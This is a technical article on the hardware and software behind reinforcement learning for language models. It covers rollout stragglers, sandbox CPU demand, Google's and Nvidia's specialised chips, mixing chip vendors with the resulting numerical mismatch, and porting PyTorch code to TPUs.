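The waiting times depend heavily on how the team divided its GPUs, and all four runs involved coding agents. Companies with more time to tune their systems should waste less GPU time. Shorter answers also need less generation. In their own tests of synchronous RL, Gholipour and colleagues found that rollouts took 49% of an average step's time with ordinary answers and 58% with long reasoning. But RL has been moving toward longer rollouts, which need more generator capacity for each trainer.

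### Dealing with slow rollouts

A straggler is a rollout that takes much longer than the others in its group. In the verl run, 3% to 8% of rollouts reached the limit of 128,000 tokens, and one straggler took 7,500 seconds, more than two hours. GRPO can't calculate advantages until it has rewards for the whole group, so one straggler delays the entire group. If 5% of rollouts reach the limit independently of one another, a group of eight has a 34% chance of including at least one, and a batch of 96 almost certainly includes one.

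One remedy is oversampling, in which the generator starts more rollouts than the trainer needs and discards the unfinished ones once enough are complete. Chen and colleagues started 2.5 rollouts for each one they used, which is why they discarded 60%, although many of those never ran to full length. Oversampling reduces waiting time but requires extra generation. It probably also biases the training data towards short attempts, since long ones are less likely to finish in time.

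Partial rollouts avoid some of that waste. The software stops a straggler, saves it and continues it in a later batch. In the slime run, the software stopped unfinished rollouts whenever a batch of 64 was full or the trainer sent new weights. But the generator deleted their KV caches, so it had to reprocess all their text before continuing. The system also had to keep each rollout's container alive, with its half-finished edits. A newer version of the model then continued from files that an older version had changed. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the run's low success rate.

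The GLM-5 team also tried separate pools of GPUs for prefill and decoding (the token-by-token part of generation), because the two compete when they share a chip. In the dense example, prefill for 10,000 tokens takes an H200 at least 0.32 seconds of arithmetic, enough time to add about 11 tokens to each of the other rollouts. The team divided each group of 64 generator GPUs into 32 for prefill and 32 for decoding. The prefill GPUs process new text and send the resulting cache to the decoding GPUs.

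Tool use makes prefill a large part of the work, because the model has to read the output of every command. Suppose a rollout makes 50 tool calls and grows steadily to 60,000 tokens. The generator processes each token once if it keeps the cache between calls, but if it loses the cache every time, it processes an average of 30,000 tokens before each turn, or 1.5 million in all. In the GLM-5 run, each server could move up to a terabyte of cache out of GPU memory to avoid this reprocessing.

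It is hard to tell how much such techniques save overall. Faster generation may make rollouts less useful, and a method that needs fewer rollouts may generate them more slowly. Of the 80 methods Gholipour and colleagues compared, only 12 were reported both to speed up generation and to reduce the amount of it needed for learning.

### What the accelerators and network have to supply

The trainer and the prefill pool mainly need fast arithmetic, as pretraining does. The trainer also needs a lot of memory, commonly 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state. For Qwen3-235B, this comes to about 3.8 terabytes, the full memory of 27 H200s, not counting intermediate results.

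Decoding needs both memory capacity, which determines how many rollouts fit, and bandwidth, which determines how fast they can all progress. Doubling only the capacity of an H200 would let it hold 190 rollouts of 10,000 tokens instead of 83. But it would also double the time per token, so total output would rise by only about 15%. Doubling only the bandwidth would double the output.

The trainer's chips exchange gradients over the network at every update. If a mixture-of-experts model spans several chips, tokens also travel between the chips in each layer to reach their experts, and every delay adds to the time per token. If prefill and decoding run in separate pools, the pools have to pass caches to each other. A 1.3 GB cache takes about 26 milliseconds to send at 50 GB a second, a typical network link speed for one H200. That is roughly as long as the full H200 above takes to generate one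 token.

After each update, the trainer sends new weights to the generator. In the Qwen3-235B run, each copy of the model needed 235 GB. Eight GPUs with a 50 GB/s link each can receive that in about 0.6 seconds if the network can supply all the copies at once, whereas a training step took more than four minutes. The connection between the trainer and the generator can therefore be slower than the connections among the chips within each, which makes it easier to put the two on separate hardware.

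### CPUs for the environments

Every coding rollout needs at least one sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine in which the model can run commands. The number of sandboxes in use is the rate at which rollouts start multiplied by how long they last. The Qwen3-235B system discarded 60% of its rollouts, so it had to start about 4.9 a second to deliver 1.95. If each lasted ten minutes, about 2,900 sandboxes would be running at once, or 11 for every GPU.

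Chen and colleagues had trouble with far fewer. In their verl experiment, which used sandboxes from the cloud company Modal, they tried 960 rollouts at once, but some sandboxes failed to start and others took up to an hour. They went down to 96, which generated rollouts inefficiently, and used 256 and then 360 in later stages. The cause was a resource limit on their account, and high numbers of sandboxes ran reliably after Modal raised it. The experiment showed that a missing CPU allocation can leave expensive GPUs idle, but it didn't find a technical limit on how many sandboxes can run at once.

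Sandboxes also fail in ways that ordinary servers seldom do, because a model in training does unexpected things. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that creates a million files and exhausts the sandbox's memory. In their Prime RL runs, many failures came from sandboxes that were never shut down and used up the quota, or from accounts that ran out of credit, and these failures often appeared late in a run.

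At a larger scale, the CPUs need their own buildings. *CPUs are Back* (Wong and Patel, 2026) describes one of Microsoft's Fairwater data centres for OpenAI, where a 48-megawatt building for CPUs and storage supports 295 megawatts of GPUs, a ratio of about one to six. RL accounts for only part of the 48 megawatts, since the building also stores data and processes what the GPUs produce.

The proportion of CPU to GPU power could rise, because accelerators are improving faster than CPUs. If the next GPUs generate rollouts three times as fast per watt and the next CPUs run sandboxes only 1.5 times as fast per watt, 295 megawatts of GPUs would need 96 megawatts of CPUs instead of 48, assuming all the CPU power goes to sandboxes. Wong and Patel reported in February 2026 that AI companies were already running out of CPUs for RL and competing with cloud providers for ordinary servers. Intel had unexpectedly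 used up its stock and was looking to raise prices.

These CPUs are in addition to those that manage accelerators. An Amazon system has one CPU for every four Trainium3 chips, and an Nvidia system has one Vera CPU for every two Rubin GPUs. TrendForce's *The Great Rebalance* puts the usual ratio in AI data centres at between 1:4 and 1:8 and predicts that agents, including their RL training, will change it. AMD's *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* makes a similar argument, though AMD sells both kinds of chip and benefits if customers buy more CPUs. Sandboxes don't require CUDA, so they are the easiest part of an RL system for Nvidia's rivals to supply.

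### Google's separate chips

Google responded to these differences by splitting its latest TPU into two designs. In *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) write that pretraining, post-training and serving now need different infrastructure. They present TPU 8t as the chip for large-scale pretraining and TPU 8i for post-training and serving. The table compares both chips with the H200, and its last two rows use the 32-billion-parameter model from the earlier example.

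| | Nvidia H200 | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 1,979 (8-bit) | 12,600 (4-bit) | 10,100 (4-bit) |
| Memory | 141 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s |
| Rollouts needed before arithmetic is the limit, ignoring caches | 206 | 483 | 294 |
| Rollouts of 10,000 tokens that fit | 83 | 140 | 195 |
| Most tokens per second at that length | 2,800 | 4,200 | 5,800 |

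(The fourth row assumes weights in the same number format as the arithmetic. The last two assume 8-bit weights on every chip.)

The two TPUs differ less than their descriptions suggest. Training on 8i instead of 8t means a fifth less peak arithmetic, and generating on 8t instead of 8i means about a quarter less bandwidth. Both need more rollouts than the H200 to reach their arithmetic limit, because arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth, even on 8i, which Google built for generation.

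TPU 8t and TPU 8i differ more in their networks. TPU 8t connects up to 9,600 chips in a grid, which suits pretraining because chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. In a mixture-of-experts model, a token may have to go to any chip, so TPU 8i uses a layout called Boardfly, which has more direct links between distant chips. In a group of 1,024 chips, data crosses at most 7 links, compared with 16 in a grid. A separate unit on each 8i chip also speeds up the steps in which processors combine their results. An 8i group has at most 1,152 chips, but that would be more than enough for a trainer the size of the one Chen and colleagues used.

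TPU 8i has 384 MB of SRAM, compared with 128 MB on TPU 8t. SRAM is very fast memory on the chip. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google chose this size to fit the KV caches of reasoning models. In the dense example, however, 384 MB holds the cache for fewer than 3,000 tokens. It can hold the cache for a long rollout only if the model is spread over several chips or has a much smaller cache. The extra SRAM should therefore help most when speed matters more than the number of rollouts per chip.

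Google had RL in mind for 8i at least by the time it began to market the chip, which Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* calls "Optimized for inference and reinforcement learning". But Vahdat traces the decision to make two chips to a forecast, several years earlier, that demand for inference would grow. The design probably suits RL mainly because generating rollouts is similar to serving users. Google also doubled the number of CPUs per 8i server, but these CPUs manage the TPUs and prepare data, so they don't replace a separate CPU fleet for sandboxes.

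*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more versions in November. TPU 8i Max puts two chips in one package, which doubles the arithmetic, SRAM and memory bandwidth of 8i, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. It saves space but leaves the balance between arithmetic and bandwidth unchanged. TPU 8tx is for confidential inference and small-scale training. In mid-November, Google Cloud still listed all four versions as "Coming soon", so the comparison above is based on specifications rather than RL runs.

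### Nvidia's Groq chips and CPU racks

Nvidia has added a chip, the Groq 3 LPU, that keeps data in SRAM instead of the larger memory a GPU uses. It uses technology that Nvidia licensed from Groq in December 2025 (CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data* (2026)). Nvidia lists 500 MB of SRAM and 150 terabytes a second of bandwidth for each chip. By those figures, the chip has 31 times the H200's bandwidth but less than 0.4% of its memory.

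The LPX rack combines 256 LPUs and has 128 GB of SRAM. If it held the 32-billion-parameter model and all the caches in SRAM, it would have room for 73 rollouts of 10,000 tokens, fewer than a single H200 can hold. Nvidia therefore sells LPX as an addition to its Rubin GPUs. The GPUs process the long context, and the two kinds of chip share the work of each layer during decoding. ServeTheHome (2026) describes GPUs as great at prefill but only "so-so" at decoding, where the LPUs help.

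The result is very fast for individual users. In a benchmark with the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4, NVIDIA reports 3,400 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of context. At that speed, a 100,000-token rollout would take about half a minute. In the dense example, a single H200 would take at least 13 minutes if it had no other work, and 49 minutes if its memory was full of other rollouts.

This could shorten the wait for stragglers. But Nvidia markets LPX for real-time inference, where users notice every second of delay. RL is a less obvious use because developers mostly care how many useful rollouts they get per dollar. Asynchronous training and partial rollouts also already let the rest of the system work while a straggler finishes. LPX would make most sense for RL runs in which a few very long attempts delay all further learning.

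Nvidia designed its Vera CPU rack with RL in mind, and presents it as a place to run sandboxes for RL and for agents in everyday use. A rack holds up to 256 CPUs with 88 cores each, or 22,528 cores, and can run more than 22,500 environments, about one per core. With the recommended 200 terabytes of memory, each environment would have nearly 9 GB. Xiaomi's training steps had about 25,000 rollouts each, so running all of a step's rollouts at once would take slightly more than one rack.

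Many environments could probably share a core, because a sandbox is mostly idle while the model generates text. A rack might then hold far more environments, limited by memory. Vera also uses low-power memory, which NVIDIA says typically draws less than 30 watts per CPU, compared with well over 100 for standard server memory. Across 256 CPUs, that saves at least 18 kilowatts.

Faster cores would do less to shorten a rollout. Nvidia says Vera compiles code, runs Python and analyses software up to 1.8 times as fast as the leading x86 CPUs, the kind that Intel and AMD make. But in the runs by Chen and colleagues, the model's text generation took most of the time. If commands and tests took 10% of a rollout, a CPU 1.8 times as fast would shorten it by only about 4%. For tasks with long simulations or large test suites, where commands might take half the time, it would shorten the rollout by about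 22%.

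## Can one training run use different kinds of chip?

The generator and the trainer are separate programs, so a developer can run them on different machines. If generation works well on chips that are cheaper, older, farther away or not made by Nvidia, RL gives Nvidia's rivals an opportunity that pretraining doesn't. Several teams have split the work this way, and some have measured savings. But most of them used only Nvidia chips, and the most detailed test of combining different vendors' chips doesn't show whether mixing them affects learning.

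### What passes between the generator and the trainer

For each rollout, the generator sends the trainer the tokens and the probability it gave each one. At four bytes per number, a rollout of 130,000 tokens comes to about a megabyte. The 25,000 rollouts in one of Xiaomi's training steps take only about 26 GB.

The new weights, which travel the other way, are much larger. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up a terabyte. Sending one copy takes 20 seconds at 400 gigabits a second, a typical link speed for one H200 inside a data centre. At 20 gigabits a second, a plausible speed between clusters, it takes 400 seconds, which is longer than a training step in Chen and colleagues' Qwen3-235B run.

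Inside a data centre, many links can carry data at once. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes RL software from RadixArk, reports that updating a one-trillion-parameter model took 53 seconds when all the weights were broadcast to every generator chip, but 7 seconds when many trainer chips each sent only the parts that a particular generator chip needed. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports 1.3 seconds for models of this size, sent from 256 GPUs to 128. Updates between clusters can take up to 145 seconds even over InfiniBand, a fast network that seldom connects data centres, according to *ROSE* (2026).

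Developers can avoid most of this traffic because few weights in the generator's copy change from one update to the next. A trainer typically keeps its weights as 32-bit numbers and rounds them to 16 bits for the generator. In the common BF16 format, values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. If an update moves weights of that size by 0.000001, a plausible amount in RL, only about one in 60 rounds to a new value.

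*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a system that sends only the weights that have changed. In a live test over the public internet, it cut data transfer more than 100-fold without affecting training. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar saving with a method that leaves the generator with exactly the same weights as a full update would. Fireworks AI, which sells RL infrastructure, says a typical update is about 2% of the model.

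| Link speed | Full copy (1 TB) | 2% update (20 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second | 20 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 20 gigabits a second | 6.7 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 0.6 gigabits a second | 3.7 hours | 4.4 minutes |

The software also has to rearrange the weights as it moves them from the trainer to the generator. *WeightBridge* (2026) explains that the two divide the model among their chips differently and may store the same weight in different layouts. A neutral format makes this easier. In one method from *Miles v0.1*, the trainer writes the weight changes to shared storage, using the weight names from the model's Hugging Face version, and each generator machine updates its own copy. The two sides need to share only a file system, not Nvidia's communication library.

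### Generating on cheaper or distant machines

Cloud companies rent out spare machines at a discount on the condition that they can take them back at any time. These machines work well for generating rollouts, because each rollout is independent of the others, but poorly for training, because losing one machine can stop the whole trainer.

*RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a reserved trainer with a changing pool of these interruptible machines. At the start of each step, the trainer's own GPUs generate rollouts for a limited time, then hand the unfinished ones to the pool and start training on the finished ones. A manager program receives each token as soon as the pool generates it, so if a machine drops out, another can read the text so far and continue. A machine that joins mid-step fetches the latest weights and starts work at once. The system keeps RL synchronous, so it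 adds no policy staleness.

All the machines had H100 GPUs. A reserved server with eight GPUs cost $83.79 an hour ($10.47 per GPU), while an interruptible server with two cost $5.32 ($2.66 per GPU). The team used one reserved server for the two smaller models and two for the largest, and compared the results with training on the reserved servers alone.

| Model | Training speed | Tokens trained per dollar | Cost per token |
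|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.66 times | +34% | −25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.97 times | +49% | −33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.51 times | +28% | −22% |

The savings come mainly from the rental price. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that split generation from training but used only reserved machines. RLBoost was 2% faster than this system when interruptible machines were plentiful, but across all the tests the reserved system cost 45% to 75% more per token. The team ran the tests on reserved hardware by replaying a real record of machine availability, so the costs are based on average cloud prices rather than what the team paid. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gain in tokens per dollar was 53% when interruptible machines were plentiful and 37% when they were scarce.

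Prime Intellect has spread generation over much greater distances. Its report *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a decentralised RL run in which trusted central machines computed the weight updates and machines the company didn't control generated the rollouts. Sending the 62 GB of weights took an average of 14 minutes, or about 0.6 gigabits a second, the slowest speed in the table above. The delay was tolerable because training was asynchronous, so the generators could keep working with older weights while the new ones were being sent. Senghaas and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, also trained asynchronously and updated the weights while rollouts were in progress.

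Cursor does something similar for a commercial product. According to Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, Cursor runs RL across three or four clusters around the world and sends compressed weight updates between them, which leaves the distant generators minutes behind the trainer. Fireworks AI supplies the infrastructure, so it has an interest in presenting this as a success. Still, distance seems manageable for generation if the developer accepts generating with slightly outdated weights.

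Older or less powerful GPUs can also help. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) describes a scheduler that assigns generation and training to different types of GPU. With models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the mixed clusters outperformed uniform ones. But an old chip may not support the number format that makes generation efficient. Nvidia's A100, for example, has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so *Miles v0.1* supports the chip only with 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which would fill 25 A100s with 80 GB each and leave no room for KV caches. Eight H200s can hold the same model at 8 bits.

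### A test with chips from three companies

Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) mixed chips from different vendors in *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*. They kept the trainer on Nvidia H800s and generated rollouts on H800s, Huawei A910X chips and BI-V150 GPUs from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. Each type of chip had its own cluster, with a 20-gigabit link between clusters. All the generators used vLLM. The last two rows of the table divide the published specifications by the hourly price.

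| | Iluvatar BI-V150 | Huawei A910X | Nvidia H800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.80 TB/s | 1.94 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| 16-bit arithmetic, trillion operations a second | 96 | 313 | 989 |
| Price per hour | $0.22 | $0.67 | $2.00 |
| Bandwidth per dollar an hour | 3.6 TB/s | 2.9 TB/s | 1.7 TB/s |
| Arithmetic per dollar an hour, trillion operations a second | 436 | 467 | 495 |

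For the same money, Nvidia's H800 offers slightly more arithmetic than the other two chips, but the Iluvatar chip offers more than twice as much bandwidth as the H800 and the Huawei chip 1.7 times as much. On paper, this favours training on Nvidia's chips and generating on the others.

The measurements partly support this. Li and colleagues tested several mixed pools with Qwen3-8B, and the one with 16 Huawei chips, 16 Iluvatar chips and no H800s produced the most tokens per dollar. At the listed prices, that pool cost about as much as seven H800s. Adding H800s lowered tokens per dollar, but it made the pool faster and shortened the wait for the slowest rollouts, because the scheduler sent the longest contexts to the H800s.

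The paper's largest figures compare different schedulers on the same chips, so they don't measure how much a developer saves by mixing vendors. Its scheduler produced up to 48% more tokens a second than the best alternative and cut the time for slow rollouts by up to 64%.

There is also little evidence on whether mixing chips affected learning. Li and colleagues compared rewards under six schedulers over 30 training iterations and found nearly identical curves. The comparison probably used only H800s, because it included a scheduler that the team left out of the mixed-pool tests for assuming identical hardware. Thirty iterations would also be too few to reveal a problem that builds up slowly.

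Other teams have run both halves of RL on a single non-Nvidia platform. LMSYS's *ROCm Support for Miles* (2026) reports a working RL loop on AMD GPUs. *RLAX* (2025) describes a system for Google's TPUs, and *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) reports tests of its framework on both Huawei's Ascend chips and GPUs. These projects show that RL can run without Nvidia, but they provide less evidence about runs in which one company's chip generates the text and another's learns from it.

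### Why two engines disagree

The training–inference mismatch comes largely from rounding, because the two engines often add the same numbers in different orders. They use different kernels, and they may also process different numbers of tokens at once or divide the model among their chips differently. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that even with identical kernels, processing one token at a time instead of a whole sequence can change the order of addition.

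RLAX's developers found the mismatch on TPUs, where the compiler merged operations differently for training and generation. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) adds that the two programs may round at different points in the calculation, and that the mismatch can make training collapse.

Using chips from two vendors adds a hardware difference. In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on an Nvidia A100 and an AMD MI210. For Jais, an 8-billion-parameter model, fewer than one in ten of the scores used to calculate token probabilities were bit-for-bit identical on the two chips.

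To find the cause, they multiplied the same matrices on both chips in three ways. With each company's own library, more than nine in ten results differed. A Triton kernel that fixed the order of the larger blocks didn't help. When they instead added the numbers one at a time in a fixed order, every result matched. The difference therefore came from the chips' built-in matrix instructions, which add numbers in an order that PyTorch settings can't control. A kernel written with portable software can run on both chips and still give different results.

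Mixture-of-experts models can turn a tiny rounding difference into a large one. Each layer has a router that scores the experts and sends the token to the highest-scoring ones. *Miles v0.1* gives an example in which the generator uses experts 2 and 7, but the trainer computes a slightly different score and uses 2 and 8. The trainer then adjusts expert 8, which wasn't used to produce the token, and leaves expert 7 unchanged.

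Ordinary bugs can look like rounding errors. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) ran both engines on 64 Huawei Ascend 910C chips and traced the mismatch between them to two faults. The engines were inconsistent in how they limited values inside the experts, and they loaded one of the router's settings at different precisions. After the team fixed both faults, the reward rose steadily over 150 updates. A team using chips from two vendors has more places to look for such faults.

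### How small differences add up

The probability of a rollout is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences multiply. If the two engines' probabilities differ by 0.1% for every token, most of the errors cancel out when the generator's probabilities are equally likely to be too high or too low, but the errors compound with each token when they are always too high.

| Tokens in the rollout | Typical overall difference if errors are random | Overall difference if errors all point the same way |
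|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 2.7 times |
| 10,000 | 11% | 22,000 times |
| 100,000 | 37% | 10⁴³ times |

Real errors lie between these extremes. They don't cancel out completely, because the generator is more likely to choose tokens whose probability it overestimates. Fuadi and colleagues measured the resulting average gap in log probability, which was about 0.00022 per token for Llama-3.1-8B. If the gap stayed the same over 10,000 tokens, it would add up to 2.2, and a typical rollout would be about nine times as probable on the Nvidia chip that generated it as on the AMD chip. The gap was slightly smaller for another model they tested and about 30 times as large for Jais.

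These figures don't show how much of the problem comes from using two vendors, since two engines on Nvidia chips would also produce different results. Fuadi and colleagues tested the effect on distillation rather than RL. They trained a small student model on the probabilities from a teacher, once with the teacher running on Nvidia chips and once on AMD. The two students gave different answers to 431 questions, or 3.1% of a standard test, but their accuracy differed by only 0.2 points. Changing the order of the training data altered 2,445 answers, so in distillation the choice of vendor mattered less than ordinary variation between runs. RL could be more sensitive, because each update changes the model that generates the next batch, so errors can compound.

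### Ways to reduce the mismatch

Many asynchronous systems use importance sampling to reweight the tokens in stale rollouts. The same method corrects for the mismatch without removing it. It weights each token by the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. If the generator gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.05, the token counts half as much. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.05, it counts five times as much. The software in *Miles v0.1* limits this ratio to 2 by default, or ignores the token.

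This correction works between any two chips, because the trainer needs only the generator's tokens and their probabilities. RadixArk relied on it in a run with the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, where the generator used 8-bit weights and the trainer used 16-bit ones. But correcting each token separately doesn't account for the tokens before it, which also came from the generator. Multiplying the ratios across the whole rollout would, but it would also produce the extreme numbers in the table above.

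Developers can also use more precise numbers, as Khatri and colleagues did for the last layer of their model. Switching both engines from BF16 to FP16, a 16-bit format with smaller rounding steps, also greatly reduces the mismatch, according to *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*. But FP16 can't represent numbers above 65,504. Values inside Jais reached about 120,000, so the model failed when Fuadi and colleagues ran it in FP16.

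Fuadi and colleagues also ran Jais in 32 bits on the AMD chip. This reduced the average squared error in its scores by 43% but took about three times as long. Leaving the feed-forward layers in 16 bits kept 94% of the improvement and took only 1.3 times as long. Raising precision on the AMD chip alone was less useful for mixture-of-experts models. In OLMoE, the share of first-layer expert choices that matched the Nvidia chip's fell from 99.5% to 92.9%, because the two chips no longer rounded in the same way. With 32-bit arithmetic on both chips, 98.4% of OLMoE's responses were identical, compared with about a third when both used BF16. A developer who mixes vendors may therefore have to accept slower arithmetic on both vendors' chips.

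The lowest-precision formats can also tie the generator and the trainer to the same vendor. In *Miles v0.1*, Nvidia's 4-bit NVFP4 format requires a Blackwell GPU and must be used at every stage that handles the weights, so a developer who wants 4-bit generation with that software can't pair a Blackwell generator with an AMD trainer. One of the software's 8-bit formats runs on both companies' recent chips.

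For mixture-of-experts models, the generator can record which experts it used for each token so that the trainer can use the same ones. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi did this in its large RL run. Xiaomi also recorded which tokens the generator was choosing from at each step, and stopped training the routers, which select the experts. Expert numbers mean the same thing on any chip, so reusing the recorded experts should work across vendors.

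Replaying experts does make rollouts much larger. *Miles v0.1* gives about 60 MB for a 32,000-token rollout in a model with 60 layers and eight experts per token. In the same format, a 130,000-token rollout from MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has 69 layers with experts, would need about 290 MB. One training step of 25,000 rollouts would then produce about 7 terabytes, several times the size of the model's weights. Sending that over a 20-gigabit link would take 48 minutes. Smaller number formats could at least halve the amount of data, but replaying experts is still easier when the generator and the trainer are close together.

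The strictest remedy is to make the two engines agree to the last bit. This requires batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result for a token no matter how many others the chip processes with it. RadixArk reduced the difference between the engines to exactly zero on two small Qwen3 models. Generation took longer, and the reward curve in the documented test was the same as without the change. Exact agreement may matter more for large mixture-of-experts models or longer runs. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) presents an exact generator mainly as a way to measure how much harm the mismatch does. *AReaL-TIK* (2026) describes work on making such kernels faster.

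Exact agreement is much harder across vendors because their chips use different matrix instructions. Adding numbers one at a time would solve the problem but leave unused the matrix hardware that makes accelerators fast. Even on a single platform, the software often favours Nvidia. According to vLLM's example *rlhf async new apis*, the library's batch-invariant mode currently needs an Nvidia GPU of the H100's generation or later. Developers who want exact agreement therefore have a reason to stay with Nvidia, while those content with importance sampling have more freedom to use other chips.

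### Reasons to keep one kind of chip

Splitting a run between two kinds of chip can reduce only part of its cost. In Xiaomi's run, rollouts accounted for 43.8% of RL spending. If another chip generated them at half the cost, the total would fall by about 22%. Moving the grading models as well would bring the saving to 28%. The developer would have to weigh this saving against the work of maintaining two sets of software and dealing with a larger mismatch.

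Identical chips can also switch between generating rollouts and training. *TIDE* (2026) describes a system that starts a training step with GPUs generating rollouts. As the rollouts finish, it moves the last few from a nearly idle GPU to the others and uses the free GPU for training. Training can't start until enough GPUs are free to hold the trainer's data, but after that more GPUs can join one at a time. RLBoost similarly uses its trainer's GPUs to generate rollouts at the start of each step. This flexibility helps when rollouts grow longer during a run, as they did for GLM-5. A generator chip that lacks training software can't switch to training.

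A company that serves many customers can use the same machines for RL when demand is low. The system in *ROSE* runs rollouts on GPUs that are also serving customers, sharing memory and computing power while keeping response times within agreed limits. Fireworks AI says Cursor also uses its production machines for rollouts. These companies get some of their rollout capacity from chips they would have bought anyway, so they would have to weigh a separate pool of cheaper chips against capacity they already have.

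But this doesn't always favour Nvidia. The generator has to match the chips that serve customers, which may differ from the trainer's chips. A company that trains on Nvidia GPUs but serves its models on TPUs or Trainium already has serving software for those chips. It could add weight updates and accurate token probabilities to that software and generate rollouts on the same chips. Companies like this are the most likely to use chips from different vendors in one RL run.

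## What it takes to move software off CUDA

A company that already serves its models on TPUs or Trainium has done part of the porting that RL requires. Most other developers start with PyTorch code that has only run on Nvidia GPUs. They have to get the code running on a new chip, make it fast enough to justify the move, and then keep a generator and a trainer working together for weeks. Google and Amazon have made it much easier to get code running. In October 2026, both released software that they say lets an existing PyTorch program run on their chips after a very small change. Making the program fast is harder, and there is much less public evidence about whole RL loops.

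### Why Google started again

Google first offered a way to run PyTorch on TPUs in 2020 with PyTorch/XLA, which collected a program's operations into a graph and passed the graph to XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) lists the faults of PyTorch/XLA. Developers had to edit their source code to mark which parts to compile, and compiling took a long time. PyTorch/XLA also lacked eager mode, PyTorch's default, which runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it. Programmers rely on eager mode to inspect intermediate results when debugging.

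PyTorch/XLA also assumed that every chip ran exactly the same program. Basile, Ko and colleagues explain in *TorchTPU* (2026) that real programs often break this assumption, for example because one process does extra work to keep a log. Developers had to find and remove such differences before their code would run properly.

The team that adapted the serving engine vLLM to TPUs first used PyTorch/XLA, which made PyTorch models easy to run but hard to optimise at a lower level, according to the vLLM project. The team later switched to TorchAX, which translates PyTorch operations into JAX, Google's own framework. SGLang's developers built a separate engine in JAX. Both approaches required rebuilding engine features on the JAX side, according to *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026).

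Google began work on TorchTPU with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025 and open-sourced it on 20 October 2026. According to PyTorch's documentation, TorchTPU is due to replace PyTorch/XLA, and SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* says it is also due to replace TorchAX. Developers who adopted either of the older tools will have to migrate again, although they can reuse many of their TPU kernels. Old CUDA code, by contrast, usually still runs on new Nvidia GPUs.

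### Eager and compiled execution

TorchTPU uses an extension point that PyTorch provides for new hardware. PyTorch's dispatcher sends each operation to Google's code instead of Nvidia's, so a developer can change `model.to("cuda")` to `model.to("tpu")` and leave most of the program unchanged.

A program can then run in several ways. Debug mode runs one operation at a time and waits for each to finish, which is slow but makes errors easy to locate. Strict mode works much like PyTorch on a GPU, sending operations one at a time without waiting for each to finish. Fused mode groups operations into larger pieces while the program runs. For the highest speed, the developer calls `torch.compile`, which captures a whole section of the model and passes it to XLA. The table shows early results, in seconds per step, from *Running PyTorch natively on Google TPUs* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026).

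| Test | Debug | Strict | Fused | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, training, 1 TPU | 2.9 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.047 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, forward pass, 1 TPU | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training, 1 TPU | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training, 8 TPUs | 48 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

Compiling made the small Gemma model nearly 14 times as fast as strict mode, but it made Llama training on one TPU only 2.4 times as fast. On eight TPUs, compiling gave no improvement over fused mode. A developer who changes only the device name runs in one of the eager modes, so the first speed measured after a port can be far below what the chip can do.

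### What the model tests cover

TorchTPU supports about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations. For the core operations that major model designs need, it also supports the backward pass, which computes the gradients used in training. According to Simpson, the team confirmed that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face run without special preparation.

In an earlier round of tests, which van Greunen and colleagues presented in April, 2,968 of 4,315 models ran on both a CPU and a TPU. Another 289 needed an operation that TorchTPU lacked, and 19 ran into bugs. The remaining 1,039 or so failed because of the test scripts, the machines or the models themselves. Excluding those, about 91% of the models worked. Only 14 missing operations accounted for all 289 unsupported models, so a small amount of work by Google could help many developers.

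These tests are less informative about a lab's private code. Popular models tend to share a few designs and use standard operations, but a lab that has spent years on Nvidia GPUs may have replaced many of those operations with its own CUDA kernels. To move to TPUs, it would have to write new kernels or go back to the standard versions, which may be slow.

### Why a working port can be slow

Simpson warns that changing "cuda" to "tpu" won't give peak speed, because the sizes of a model's matrices, the operations it uses and the way developers divide it among chips may all suit a GPU better.

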